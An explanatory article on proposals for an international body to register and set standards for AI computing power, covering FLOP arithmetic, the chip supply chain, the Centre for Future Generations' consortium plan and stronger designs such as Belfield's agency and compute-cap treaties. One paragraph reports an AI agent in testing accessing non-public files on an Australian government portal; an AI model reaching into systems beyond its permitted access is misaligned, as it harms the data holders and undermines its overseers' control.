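# Proposals for an international institution to set standards for AI computing power

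## What is compute, and why set international standards for its use?

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and building the most capable AI models requires a great deal of it. Several researchers and think tanks have therefore proposed an international body that would record who owns large amounts of compute and set standards for its use. In the most direct proposal, *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (2024), the Centre for Future Generations asked the G7 countries to back an International Compute Governance Consortium. Other proposals would add inspections, certificates or limits on who may buy chips. None of these proposals has been put into practice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of the engineering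 such schemes would need, places the international proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip carries out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP; one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and the total amount of computation in a training run, the process that produces an AI model, in FLOP.

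A large run is far too much for one chip, so developers closely network thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on one task. Belfield (2023) defines compute as a "specialised stack of software and hardware" that includes memory and networking as well as processors. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so a cluster achieves only a fraction of its theoretical peak speed. Engineers call this fraction the cluster's utilisation.

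Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which a US executive order of October 2023 obliged developers to notify the government. Suppose that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and that utilisation is 40%. Each chip then delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip gets through roughly 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, and the run needs

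10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

A single chip would take nearly 8,000 years to complete this training run. With half as many chips as in the example, the developer would wait 180 days instead of 90, so a rule about the size of training runs and a rule about the size of clusters can apply to different people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the power draw of a system of eight such chips at 10.2 kilowatts. The example's 4,000 systems would draw about 41 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking.

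This amount of hardware is not unusual by 2026 standards. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the world's stock is equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The example would use about one six-hundredth of that.

Once training ends, every answer or action the model produces takes further computation, known as inference. A single copy of a model might run on a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies. Before ChatGPT was released, Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. A standard for the "use" of compute could address training, inference or both. Most proposals concentrate on training because, as Sastry and colleagues explain, an outsider is unlikely to find every computer running a copy of a finished model, especially if somebody has stolen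 or published it, whereas the original training run is large and happens in few places.

Developers buy all this hardware because more compute has produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's basic performance improves smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, and developers made up the difference by spending more. Compute is still only a rough measure of what a model can do, and more efficient methods keep weakening the link between compute and risk.

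### Why compute attracts regulators

Besides compute, AI development relies mainly on data, algorithms and skilled people. The usual case for regulating compute rather than these inputs is that compute can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and few firms produce it. Sastry and colleagues set out this argument at length, and the Centre for Future Generations adopts it. Each of these four claims is true, with some qualification.

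Large computing clusters are detectable because they need an industrial building, heavy cooling, a grid connection and several permits. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts as of 2023. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice the consumption of New York City. But finding a data centre does not reveal what it is running. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. An owner could also put a cluster underground, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer located there.

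Compute, unlike talent, is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. In practice, though, outsiders have no such count. Epoch AI has to estimate the number from revenue figures and other indirect evidence because manufacturers mostly do not disclose exact sales, and it warns of significant uncertainty. Governments are hardly better placed. Ansari found that the compute rules of the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. A supporter of a compute registry (a record of large clusters, their owners and their capacity) would see the lack of a count as an argument for creating the registry, since chips can be counted.

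Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it for free, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Rental makes chips harder to control, because a company that may not buy a chip can use one in another country over the internet. US export controls dealt with physical shipments for years before the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of processing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS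 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 H100s. On the assumptions above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule applies far below the scale at which the 2023 order required notice of a training run.

The fourth property, concentrated production, needs more room, because it is the one most likely to change.

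### The supply chain in 2026

Making and deploying an advanced AI chip involves several companies. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and TSMC of Taiwan makes it using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Specialist firms, mostly Korean, supply the memory. A cloud company or AI developer then installs the finished chips in a data centre and often rents them out.

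Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this chain with the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinate nuclear export controls, keeps a list of dual-use goods, which have both civil and weapons uses. Each good on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps of the AI chain have one to three. The comparison is between finished goods and steps in a process, and it covers "many" steps, not all, but the difference is large enough that the contrast still holds.

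Most of Belfield's picture still held in 2026, but chip design had opened up. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a commercial data vendor, still lists ASML as the sole maker of EUV machines and TSMC as the only company that fabricates and packages these chips at scale. But Epoch AI finds that Google held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, chiefly in chips it designed itself. Market-share figures are weaker evidence of the change. Sastry and colleagues, using figures from before 2024, gave Nvidia over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. WireScreen gives it about 85% of AI accelerators, a wider category, so the two figures don't show whether Nvidia's share fell.

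China is the harder case because it has a second, small supply chain. The United States and the Netherlands restrict exports of EUV machines, but AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes advanced chips without them. It uses older deep-ultraviolet tools and exposes the same chip several times, which yields much finer features than a single exposure could. Testimony that the Hudson Institute published in 2026 cites an estimate that Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity that year as the United States. An estimate from a Washington think tank deserves some caution, but this one is consistent with public complaints about shortages from executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek.

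Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's supply in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch's data miss some owners, so the exact share is uncertain.

Which of these concentrations matters depends on what an international body is for. If the aim is to have owners report their clusters, it helps that five American companies own most of them. If the aim is to withhold chips from rule-breakers, the body would depend on the governments that can give orders to the few chip manufacturers. It could exclude rule-breakers only while those governments cooperated, and this power might also weaken over time. Ansari argues that manufacturing will not stay this concentrated indefinitely, and that the technical devices treaty verification most needs could take so long to develop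 and install that the opportunity closes first.

None of this shows that governing compute is wise. Sastry and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which of their own policy ideas were desirable. They warn that governing compute could threaten privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and give too much power to whoever controls the chips. They recommend that regulators leave small-scale computing alone.

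### The argument for acting internationally

A government persuaded by these arguments could regulate just the data centres in its own territory. The case for also setting international standards has four premises, some stronger than others.

One argument for international standards is that the risks of AI cross borders. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that helps somebody design a pathogen or a computer virus, which then spreads regardless of where the model was trained. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a milder case from 2026, in which an agent belonging to OpenAI, an American company, accessed non-public files on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. An Australian review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. The agent was still in testing and had no customers, so an Australian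 law on AI products sold in Australia would not have covered it. The incident is good evidence that AI development in one country can cause problems in another. It is weaker evidence for compute standards in particular, because it depended on the agent's tools and network access as well as the underlying model.

The second premise is that firms can move. Data centres cost billions of dollars and stay where they are built, but customers can rent elsewhere. Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several providers or jurisdictions. The United States made a similar assumption in its rule of November 2026, which requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that the risk of diversion there is unusually high. But that rule concerns companies evading a ban. It is less certain that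 a developer would go abroad to escape a moderate safety standard, since few places have 32,000 chips to spare. The rule also suggests an alternative to international action, since a state with enough control over the supply chain can extend its own law to data centres abroad.

National rules diverge. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The American executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, but a new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing. In 2024 Belfield saw the thresholds settling around 10²⁶ and expected companies to welcome harmonised rules, because no developer wants to give a dozen regulators the same information in a dozen formats. Companies do have that interest, but convergence needs a firmer basis if one president can undo it. National measures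 can also have effects abroad. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

The last reason for international standards is assurance between rivals. A government that slows its own developers wants to know that others are doing the same, so that they don't gain an advantage. Belfield gives this as a main reason for international monitoring, and Sastry and colleagues observe that arms-control agreements have often depended on it. Providing this assurance would be the hardest task for an institution. States could address borderless risks, mobile customers and divergent rules by writing common standards and applying them at home, but mutual distrust requires someone to check compliance. A state will find it hard to accept checks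 on facilities whose capacity it regards as a strategic secret.

### Four things a body might do

A compute body, as the term is used here, is any international institution whose mandate includes standards for the use of compute. Proposals for such a body differ mostly in how many of four functions it would perform.

An international institution could gather data on who owns large clusters, where they are, how much capacity they have and perhaps what they are used for. The international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss is one example. The institution could set standards, for instance on what a developer must assess before a large training run or what a cloud provider must find out about its clients. It could verify compliance through audits, inspections or devices on the chips themselves. It could also control access, to keep the hardware from states or firms outside the rules.

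The Consortium would do only the first two. Its members would require owners of large clusters to report them, and the Consortium would use that information to write standards. Under the Centre for Future Generations' plan, "a potential future multilateral organisation" would control access, and the Consortium would prepare for its creation. The plan does not include inspectors.

Other designs go further. Belfield's International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres, while his Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to countries without a certified regulatory regime. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) outlines a body that would negotiate safety standards, certify compliance through on-chip verification and send auditors when someone disputes the result. The further down this list a design is, the more it depends on technology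 that, in Ansari's assessment, engineers have not yet built to the necessary standard. The Consortium could start with reporting forms, but rival governments would have to trust one another's figures.

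## What would the International Compute Governance Consortium do?

The Istituto Affari Internazionali, a foreign-policy think tank in Rome, invited a contribution from the Centre for Future Generations on the occasion of Italy's 2024 G7 presidency. Four of the Centre's researchers, Eva Behrens, David Janků, Bengüsu Özcan and Max Reddel, responded with a five-page commentary dated 22 May 2024, about three weeks before the G7 leaders met in Apulia. Some of its gaps are to be expected because it is a policy pitch, not a draft treaty.

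The proposal for the consortium builds on the Hiroshima Process principles for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 published in October 2023. The principles call for measures to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle", but the proposal argues that governments were covering only the later part of that lifecycle. It argues that bodies such as Britain's AI Safety Institute mostly examine models that developers have already built, and that examiners understand the inner workings of models too poorly to generalise from their test results. The proposal concludes that oversight should begin before development does, and that compute is the most convenient thing to oversee at that stage.

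This is a reasonable argument for looking earlier, but the tests would still be weak. A regulator who knew that a company was about to use a great deal of compute would know when to test the resulting model, but would need a reliable test to find out whether it was dangerous.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), published two months before the commentary, had already recommended putting compute at the centre of G7 and G20 discussions, because the compute industry is global and national monitoring would not last without some international agreement. The commentary added a proposal for a named institution and listed its tasks.

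### From membership to standards

The G7 countries would support the Consortium and help found it, but any country could join, and the members would govern it together. The proposal states that coherent international action is impossible without some major countries outside the G7, such as China. It suggests recruiting members through the AI Safety Summits, which Britain began in 2023, and through the G20, which includes China and India.

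The Consortium would begin by setting up a Global Compute Registry. Anyone who possesses a large cluster "located or operating in the member states" would have to report its location and capacity. Owners would also report changes of possession, especially if part of a cluster goes to a non-member state. Before giving somebody else access, at home or abroad, an owner would verify the user's identity. The owner would also report the type of use, for instance whether the user is training a specialised or a general model and what applications and risks the user foresees. The proposal compares this with Know Your Customer rules, which require banks to check who their clients are. Once a year the registry would publish the amount of compute available worldwide and project its growth. Since the reporting duty would cover only member states, the worldwide figure would partly be an estimate unless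 nearly every country joined.

A second instrument, the Compute Resource Impact Assessment, is a protocol for judging the economic, social and environmental effects of how the world allocates compute. It would set the compute threshold above which training counts as high-risk, and revise it regularly. It would also examine how compute is spread across sectors, populations and regions, out of concern that a skewed distribution holds back useful, low-risk research in poorer places. Finally, it would cover the carbon footprint of clusters and of chip manufacturing.

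The Consortium would write standards for the responsible use and distribution of compute only after collecting this information. The commentary contains no sample standard. It describes the standards as "safety-first" and predicts that they would not affect the vast majority of AI models, since most models need little compute to train. Collecting information first makes sense, because it is hard to write good rules for an industry without data on it. But it also means that governments would join, and make their companies report, before they knew what the standards would require.

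The separate organisation to control access would come last, and would aim to keep malicious or careless actors from getting enough compute to do significant damage. On its website, the Centre for Future Generations describes the plan more boldly, as a "Global Compute Governance Consortium" to "regulate and track" compute, but the commentary gives the Consortium no power to regulate anybody. A wary government would notice that by registering its clusters now, it is also compiling the list that a future access authority would use.

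### One cluster, from declaration to sale

Suppose a cloud company in a member state owns a cluster of 120,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as in the earlier example. The company declares the cluster's location and its total capacity of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that example's power draw per chip, the cluster would use about 153 megawatts before cooling, so the environmental assessors can start from the same declaration.

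A developer now rents 40,000 of the chips for 90 days to train a general-purpose model. The company checks the developer's identity and reports the purpose, the foreseen uses and the risks. At 40% utilisation the run amounts to

40,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That would exceed the high-risk threshold whether the Consortium copied the European figure of 10²⁵ or the American 10²⁶. The consequences would depend on standards that nobody has written, which might require a risk assessment or better security. Without them, the registry would only record that somebody carried out a high-risk run. The commentary also sets no deadline for the report, so it could arrive after training has finished, which would defeat the purpose of acting before development.

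Suppose instead that the company trains its own model. The duty to report use applies when an owner provides access to "any domestic or foreign entity", and a company that uses its own chips provides access to nobody. Read literally, the text would miss the in-house training runs of Google, the largest owner of compute. This gap is probably unintended, since the registry would track use as well as ownership, and a drafter could fix it in one sentence.

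After the rental ends, the company sells 30,000 chips to a buyer in a non-member state. The company reports the transfer, but the buyer has no obligations to the Consortium. The buyer could use the chips to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days without telling anyone.

The Consortium could not block the sale. National export law might, but American law on this point has changed repeatedly. The AI Diffusion Rule expanded licence requirements for advanced chips in January 2025, but the Commerce Department later told its officers not to enforce it, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a briefing by the law firm Akin. Business Today's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026) reports that the department submitted a draft on global chip access for review in February 2026 and withdrew it within weeks, giving no reason. The narrower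 rule on remote access came later. The registry would at least keep a record of the transfer despite such changes, and a member government could use it to ask the buyer's government where the chips went.

The sale also leaves the seller with 90,000 chips, or 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The American reporting rules set the threshold for a large cluster at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If the Consortium used the same threshold, the seller would drop out of the registry too, even though its cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 32 days.

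### What the commentary leaves open

The commentary does not say how large "large-scale" is. It cites as its precedent the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which covered machines in a single data centre, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published a draft rule to carry out the order, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The draft raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-centre condition. An owner could avoid reporting under the order by splitting a cluster between two sites, but under the draft rule this would work only if the link between them was slow. The agency estimated that between zero and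 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. Lower thresholds could bring in universities and hospitals, so the choice of threshold would largely determine how much opposition the registry meets.

The precedent is also narrower than the commentary suggests. The order required owners to report the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters. It only told the Commerce secretary to propose a rule on reporting foreign access, limited to foreign customers who train large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The commentary says the order required reports on access given to "any foreign entities". A register of every customer, including domestic ones, would go well beyond what the United States had planned.

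Confidentiality is the omission most likely to cause trouble with companies. A competitor could use a cluster's capacity and customer list to guess who is preparing a new model and roughly how big it will be. The American agency called this information "extremely sensitive" and promised to protect it under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The Consortium proposal aims to make large concentrations of compute "transparent" but does not specify to whom. That could mean a public database or a closed file from which the staff publish only yearly totals. The closed file seems much more realistic, but governments would still have to trust an international staff with the details.

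The registry would cover the public and private sectors, and the commentary makes no exception for military or intelligence computing. States would almost certainly demand one to protect their secrets. If they got one, each state would decide for itself which clusters counted as military, which would make the totals less reliable.

The Consortium would have no inspectors, unlike the regime described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). In that design, chip manufacturers report what they produce and sell, and inspectors compare these reports with factory logs, customs papers and purchase data from large users. If a manufacturer reported selling 120,000 chips to the company in the example and the company declared only 80,000, inspectors would notice the discrepancy. The Consortium would receive reports only from owners, so it would have no record of an owner who didn't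 report.

The commentary also proposes no penalties. It says that owners "would be required" to report, but an international institution cannot normally give orders to companies, so each member would have to pass its own law. The commentary does not say what happens if a member fails to do so, or if a company lies. The American agency could rely on an act that lets the government demand records and inspect premises. Under its draft, a company would notify the agency every quarter of its plans for the next six months, answer follow-up questions within 30 days and, if it fell below the thresholds, keep filing for seven more quarters. The seller in the example would therefore have had to keep filing for almost two years.

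The commentary says only that members would "co-govern" the Consortium, not how they would vote. If every decision needed consensus, the United States or China could veto any threshold. If a simple majority were enough, countries with no large clusters could write rules for the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. The commentary acknowledges that national interests differ and calls it a challenge to respect them while remaining effective, but it does not suggest how to do so.

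They also leave out a budget. Companies would probably have only a modest amount of extra work if the Consortium asked for no more than the American draft did. The agency estimated that its draft would add 5,000 hours of work a year for all new respondents together, which is about 330 hours each if shared among 15 companies. Reporting every customer would take longer, and there is no comparable estimate of the staff time needed to read the reports.

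The registry is supposed to come first, but it cannot open without arrangements for confidentiality and national enforcement. These are therefore harder to leave until later than the budget and the voting rules, which a five-page commentary would normally leave to negotiators.

### Safety, fair distribution and the environment

The impact assessment would give one institution three different concerns. The practical argument for combining them is that all three need much the same data, and companies would rather fill in one form than three. A cluster's capacity shows what could be trained on it, its owner and users show who has access to compute, and its location and power draw are a starting point for estimating its emissions.

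There is also a political case for having the Consortium measure how unequally compute is distributed and keep the issue on the agenda. Countries without large clusters might join for that reason, whereas they would gain little from a body that only supervised such clusters. The benefit to them would still be limited, because the Consortium would have no chips or money to distribute.

However, the three aims can conflict. For example, a large data centre in a poor country with coal-fired electricity and no AI regulator would make distribution fairer but add to the carbon footprint. A safety official might prefer to keep large clusters in a few places that are easy to monitor. The phrase "safety-first" suggests that safety would take priority, but the commentary does not specify this for such a case. If safety did take priority, a poor country that had joined for fairer distribution would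 feel cheated.

More aims also give governments more reasons to object. When the G7's digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026, the environmental effect of AI was a main point of dispute with the United States. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) describes a final text that treats the subject only as a question of energy use. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, acknowledged that France had wanted to go further on sustainability, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. Agreement would probably be harder in the Consortium, which would need China and India to agree on standards, than among seven allied governments writing a declaration. Still, the ministers narrowed the passage on the environment and kept the rest of the text. The Consortium could similarly record power use and leave out carbon standards.

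A separate institution may be better suited to distributing compute. The organisers of a session at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum (IGF) wanted to develop a prototype for a Global Alliance for Computational Power, modelled on Gavi, the alliance that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines (IGF, *Bridging the Compute Divide*, 2025). Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide* lists speakers from the UN's industrial development agency, OpenAI and the Canadian government. Such an alliance would try to get compute to people who lack it, which a standards body cannot do. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues more generally for dividing AI governance among several institutions.

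It seems better to share a registry but set the standards separately. One institution can collect the data for everybody, but if it must also agree on fairness and carbon before it can publish a safety standard, that standard will probably be late. This is more a judgement about how governments tend to negotiate than a finding, because the Paris dispute is only one episode.

### What became of the proposal

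The American reporting scheme did not last. By the time the commentary appeared, the Commerce Department had collected some information through a mandatory survey, which it sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models. The draft rule would have turned the survey into quarterly reports. AGORA's entry under the same title (2024), in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished that November. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 earlier measures and gives no reason specific to AI. The survey is evidence that a government can make companies hand over this kind of data. But the commentary's plan was to build on the American scheme and integrate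 it with others, and the scheme lost its legal basis eight months after the commentary appeared.

Other foundations have held up better. The EU's compute threshold is still in place, and CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety* reports that the ministers in Paris reaffirmed the Hiroshima Process and its reporting framework. That framework coordinates how developers assess and reduce risks, so it can't replace a register of hardware.

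No G7 text appears to have taken up the Consortium. At Apulia in June 2024, the first summit after the commentary, the leaders promised to coordinate their AI rules more closely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 Apulia Declaration including measures regarding artificial intelligence* (2024). Digital Watch's *G7 Italy summit unveils AI action plan* reports that they also created a contact group on semiconductors, a closer subject, but the group dealt with challenges facing the chip industry. The declaration by the industry and technology ministers who met in Montréal in December 2025 presented their work as a matter of competitiveness and prosperity (G7, 2025). The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), from the Paris meeting, lists commitments on AI safety, AI adoption, digital resilience and efficiency, and children's online safety.

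Frontier AI was much more prominent at the Evian summit in June 2026, where heads of AI companies joined the leaders for a working session. In their economic statement, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers, central bankers and cybersecurity experts to study frontier models, but did not mention compute. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes a further agreement on sharing data and on "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. The G7 therefore agreed on common standards for testing models rather than for compute, although the Consortium proposal had described model testing as insufficient.

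The leaders also discussed access. Days earlier, the US directive to Anthropic had cut off two of its models worldwide. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes talks on a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries or companies use advanced American models, while the European Commission was planning large computing facilities of its own. The commentary's proposals were meant to keep compute from dangerous users, but America's allies at Evian were worried about losing access themselves. A government in that position might welcome a register that shows how much it depends on foreign compute, but it has less reason to support a future authority that could restrict its supply.

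Bitter points out that the Evian arrangements leave China out. The Consortium proposal aimed to bring China in through the G20, which the United States hosts in 2026.

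## Which stronger institutions have been proposed?

The Consortium would have no inspectors or penalties, so a country could stop following its standards whenever it wanted. Several other designs are meant to prevent this, and they differ most in what would happen to a government that ignored the rules. Three of them appeared in 2023, before the Consortium proposal.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that international bodies could do for AI and groups them into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to assess the abilities and dangers of advanced AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It would have no power over anyone, and Ho and colleagues doubt that it could reach a consensus. One reason is that there is so little research to assess, whereas a recent climate assessment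 drew on 14,000 papers. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run jointly by governments and companies, would buy or build AI systems and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the particle-physics laboratory CERN, would bring leading researchers together and give them computers and access to companies' models.

Only the remaining model, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards. It would also help countries apply them and might monitor compliance. Governments could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or the organisation could audit national regulators or inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring will be harder to agree on.

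They suggest that members could make other countries take part by sharing AI technology or compute only with participants, or by refusing to import AI from countries that the organisation has not certified. Other researchers have since worked out both ideas in detail.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, an approach called jurisdictional certification. The IAIO would judge whether a country's laws meet the international standard and whether its regulator can enforce them. The regulator would deal with the companies. Military and intelligence systems would be exempt, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slower and harder than civilian regulation.

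Under the proposed standards, each country would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator beforehand. The developer itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Anyone running a data centre with more than, say, 1,000 AI chips would need the third kind, and would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed developers.

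Under the example figures, a developer could train a model that needs a licence in a data centre too small to need one, where the operator has no duty to check. On the assumptions about chip speed and utilisation used earlier, 1,000 chips perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and 900 chips take only three days longer. Trager and colleagues say that it may be better to measure a data centre by its total speed, and that regulators should watch for developers who split a training run between sites.

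Having each government regulate its own companies protects secrets. International inspectors in the leading laboratories would learn things that rival governments want to know, whereas under the IAIO only a laboratory's national regulator would inspect it. Countries too small to run a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, though they would still have to punish offenders themselves. The same secrecy problem arises when the IAIO writes its standards, because setting a good limit on training compute requires knowing how efficient the newest methods are. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could sometimes accept a standard on one government's recommendation, without the technical explanation. It is hard to imagine China accepting an American limit on those terms, or the United States accepting a Chinese one.

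Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country chips. The model is aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight fails the international standard. Trager and colleagues add an optional rule that a country must write these trade bans into its law to be certified.

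That rule would make governments more likely to enforce the bans. Punishing a rule-breaker normally costs the punisher money, so each government would prefer that others did it. If the bans were already law everywhere, they would apply unless governments acted to lift them. Trager and colleagues cite research which found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

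The import ban would be difficult to apply, however, because a customs officer cannot see which AI model helped to design a car, whereas an aviation authority knows where an airline comes from. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to evolve. A ban would be easier to enforce on AI services sold directly, such as chatbots, than on all products made with the help of AI.

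The IAIO's threat would also be much weaker against a large economy than against the countries that develop the least AI. If the United States or China failed an audit, other countries would have to give up a huge market and much of the world's best AI to enforce the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one key state left, others could follow until the agreement was weakened or collapsed.

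### An agency, and then a chip agreement

Belfield's proposal relies on chip sellers instead of buyers of AI products. He models it on nuclear controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty places restrictions on nuclear exports to countries that do not accept IAEA checks. For AI, an International AI Agency would do the checking, and a Secure Chips Agreement would restrict chip exports. The agency would monitor companies and computing clusters directly, though Belfield sees this as a difference of degree from the IAIO.

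The agency would have two purposes, to keep frontier AI safe and secure and to spread its benefits. It would grow out of existing institutions in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the most advanced models and share the results. Belfield expected this to happen during 2025.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to exchange data, such as notice that a company is about to start training. If they all adopt the same way of testing for a danger, that procedure is in effect a standard.
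3. Governments turn such practices into agreed standards at the international AI summits, preferably with a permanent secretariat.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by checking whether companies have published the safety policies they promised. Later, the agency could monitor data centres remotely.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for tampering.

Governments could stop at any phase of this plan and still have something useful. But the first three phases would involve only institutes and summits, with no real agency, and the standards would not bind anyone who declined to adopt them. The G7's June 2026 agreement on common ways of assessing models belongs to this early stage. Belfield himself says building the institutions could take years or decades.

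Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that governments agreed on how dangerous nuclear weapons were but do not agree about AI. Belfield answers that the tests in phase 1 will supply the evidence. The agency would then depend on the kind of testing that the Consortium proposal treats as too weak to rely on. A convincing demonstration of danger might well bring governments together, but a model that passes its tests could leave them as divided as before. Other critics object that AI is intangible software. Belfield's reply to them is stronger, because training a frontier model requires a great deal of hardware even if the trained model fits on a few disks.

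The Secure Chips Agreement would have four phases. First, each advanced AI chip would get a unique identity and an entry in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next, sellers would document every transfer, so that if a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Manufacturers would then build in security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location. In the last phase, members would stop selling large quantities of advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant.

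Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers with lax rules as tax havens attract money. The agreement would leave most chips unregulated, since state-of-the-art AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate from his work with Sastry and colleagues. It would also need few active members, because the suppliers are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

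The first three phases would also improve existing export controls, so these countries could begin without deciding whether to go on to the fourth. That makes the plan easier for suppliers to accept, but countries that buy chips might be less willing, because they would be helping to build a tracking system without knowing whether suppliers would later use it to cut them off.

### Capping compute

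The IAIO and Belfield's agency would allow a training run of any size if the developer met the conditions. Three other designs would forbid large runs or make them physically difficult.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) provides a full treaty text. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), credits it to both Miotti and Akash Wasil. States would ban civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti expects them to lower as algorithms improve.

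These limits are very low. At the speed assumed above, a single chip reaches 10²¹ FLOP in 29 days, and about 320 chips reach 10²⁴ in three months. The treaty forbids the "possession and use" of systems above the cap as well as the making of new ones. Belfield puts GPT-4, which was already on sale when Miotti wrote, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so under a literal reading the treaty would have required governments to take it off the market.

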